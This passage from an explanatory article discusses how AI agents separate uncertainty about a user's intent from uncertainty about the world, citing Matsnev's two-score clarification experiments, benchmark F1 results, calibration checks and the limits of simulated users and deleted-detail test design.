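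An agent that asks for clarification only when its overall uncertainty is high would miss many of these questions. The models almost never asked for clarification, but their prompt told them to give only a one-sentence answer, so this is weak evidence of how they normally behave. Most of the tests used older models, such as GPT-4.1, but the same decline appeared in a smaller check on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

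*Why Don't You Know?* controls whether the question is clear but not whether the fact is available. It can only sort clear questions by whether the model answered them correctly, and it cannot tell whether a model knows the answer to a question with no definite meaning. Agents that use tools are easier to test, because a tester can remove a record from the database without changing the request.

### Two scores in practice

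Matsnev tested agents that report one score for the request and another for the action. The tests used two benchmarks, one in which the agent shops online and one in which it does household chores in a text-based simulation. Matsnev made about half the tasks unclear by deleting details, so that a shopping request might lose its colour and material, or a chore might become "put a mug somewhere". The agent rated its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 and had to ask for clarification if the rating reached 0.5.

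The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of unclear tasks on which the agent asked a question with the share of its questions that concerned unclear tasks. Averaged over five models, F1 on the household benchmark rose from 0.39 with a single confidence score to 0.68 with two scores. On the shopping benchmark it rose from 0.18 to 0.46.

These gains are less impressive than they look. When half the tasks are unclear, an agent that asks every time gets an F1 of 0.67, almost the same as the household average. The two-score agents did classify more household tasks correctly, 68% compared with 50% for always asking. Some of the improvement may also come from the instructions. The single-score agents were also told to ask if the goal was unclear, but the two-score prompt included a long explanation of what counts as unclear and an instruction to be meticulous.

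The average also hides large differences, even for one model:

| GPT-5.1 with two scores | Shopping | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear tasks on which it asked | 10.5% | 48.4% |
| Questions that concerned unclear tasks | 26.7% | 93.8% |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.64 |

In the shop, GPT-5.1 missed nine in ten unclear requests and asked mostly about complete ones. A complete request lists more details to match, so the agent may have asked the user when it couldn't find the right product. If so, uncertainty about the world was affecting its score for the request. The results can't show whether this happened, because Matsnev varied only the request, which is half of the crossed test. The other half would be to hide facts, such as the colours in the product listings, while leaving requests complete. The request score should then stay the same.

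The same score also meant different things for different models. When Matsnev raised the threshold for asking from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household benchmark, GPT-5.1's F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.07, while DeepSeek-v3.2's rose from 0.72 to 0.88.

The agents' confidence in their actions was too high throughout. For GPT-5.1, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, depending on the benchmark and method. On the household benchmark without deleted details, the length of a run predicted failure at least as well as confidence did. The two-score agent's confidence, combined over all its steps, ranked a successful run above a failed one 90% of the time. Ranking shorter runs above longer ones did so 99% of the time.

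Average task success across five benchmarks, including three with no deleted details, fell from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with two. Matsnev attributes this to the agent using part of its limited reasoning to assess the request instead of doing the task. Such a small drop could be due to chance, since each model attempted only 100 tasks per benchmark. GPT-5.1's success on one set of simulated websites fell much further, from 32.1% to 19.2%.

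### Checking calibration

An estimate can respond to the right source and still be too high or too low. Estimates are *calibrated* if, for example, claims given a 70% probability turn out to be true about 70% of the time. To check an assistant's intent estimates, a developer can record the probability it gives each reading of a request, have it ask the user which one they meant, and compare the probabilities with the replies. To check its world estimates, the developer can compare its probabilities with what the booking system shows.

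The two estimates need separate checks because their errors can cancel. Suppose a booking succeeds only if the assistant has understood the request and the flight has seats, and these two conditions are independent. For each booking, the assistant is 90% sure it has understood and 60% sure the flight has seats, so it expects to succeed 54% of the time. If it has actually understood 60% of requests and 90% of flights have seats, it will also succeed 54% of the time. Its overall confidence is calibrated, but it will keep checking for seats when it should be asking the user what they meant.

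The test must also cover cases where the assistant is confident. If it asks users what they meant only when it is unsure, nobody will find out how often it confidently misreads a request. It should therefore also ask about a small random sample of the requests it thinks it understands, and look up a sample of the facts it thinks it knows. Complaints are a poor substitute, because some users won't notice a mistake and others won't report it.

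A 0.5 on Matsnev's request score means that the user has left at least one choice open, so the score isn't a probability. A developer could still make it useful by recording, for each level of the score, how often the user's reply changed what the agent was about to do. If the agent samples possible readings of a request, the developer also needs to check how often those readings included what the user actually meant.

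Checking calibration can't replace the crossed test. If 60% of users who say "later" mean this evening, an assistant that always answers "60%" is calibrated, even if it ignores everything else those users tell it.

### Simulated users, deleted details and undecided people

The users in these tests are often too helpful. In Matsnev's benchmarks, any request for clarification on an unclear task reveals the complete original goal, so the agent gets full credit without working out what to ask. Real users answer the question they were asked, and they may not know the answer. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that someone can usually explain what they want done but may lack a detail needed to do it. If a passenger doesn't know which terminal their connecting flight leaves from, the test should count that as uncertainty about the world rather than about what the passenger wants.

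Deleting a detail doesn't always make a request unclear. Some people who ask for a shirt don't mind what colour it is, so an agent can buy them any shirt that fits. Other missing details have an obvious default. Nahum and colleagues give the example "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", which could refer to Canadian or Australian money but most likely refers to American money. Deletion can also leave clues, such as "that region" or "put something in container", which an agent could learn to recognise without understanding what is missing.

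Writing good unclear questions is hard. For *Why Don't You Know?*, GPT-5 wrote 592 of them by removing details from clear ones. Human annotators accepted only 348 unchanged, edited 218 and rejected 26. GPT-5 often removed so much that only "Who said that?" remained, or so little that the answer was still obvious. Naturally unclear requests are a better source, and they are common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in one collection of Google searches were ambiguous. A tester could ask the person who wrote such a request what they meant and use the reply as the label.

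Comparing an intent estimate with the user's reply works as a test only if the user already had something definite in mind. If a user hadn't chosen a day before the assistant asked, the question partly shaped the reply, so an estimate that matches it is a correct prediction of the effect of asking rather than of what the user already wanted.

A tester can look for this by changing the order of the options. Suppose 60% of users choose this evening when the assistant mentions it first, and 40% do when it mentions tomorrow first. If the order was assigned at random, it swayed at least roughly 20% of users. The tester should label such requests as undecided instead of treating either answer as correct. The assistant could show these users the fares and arrival times for both days before asking them to choose.
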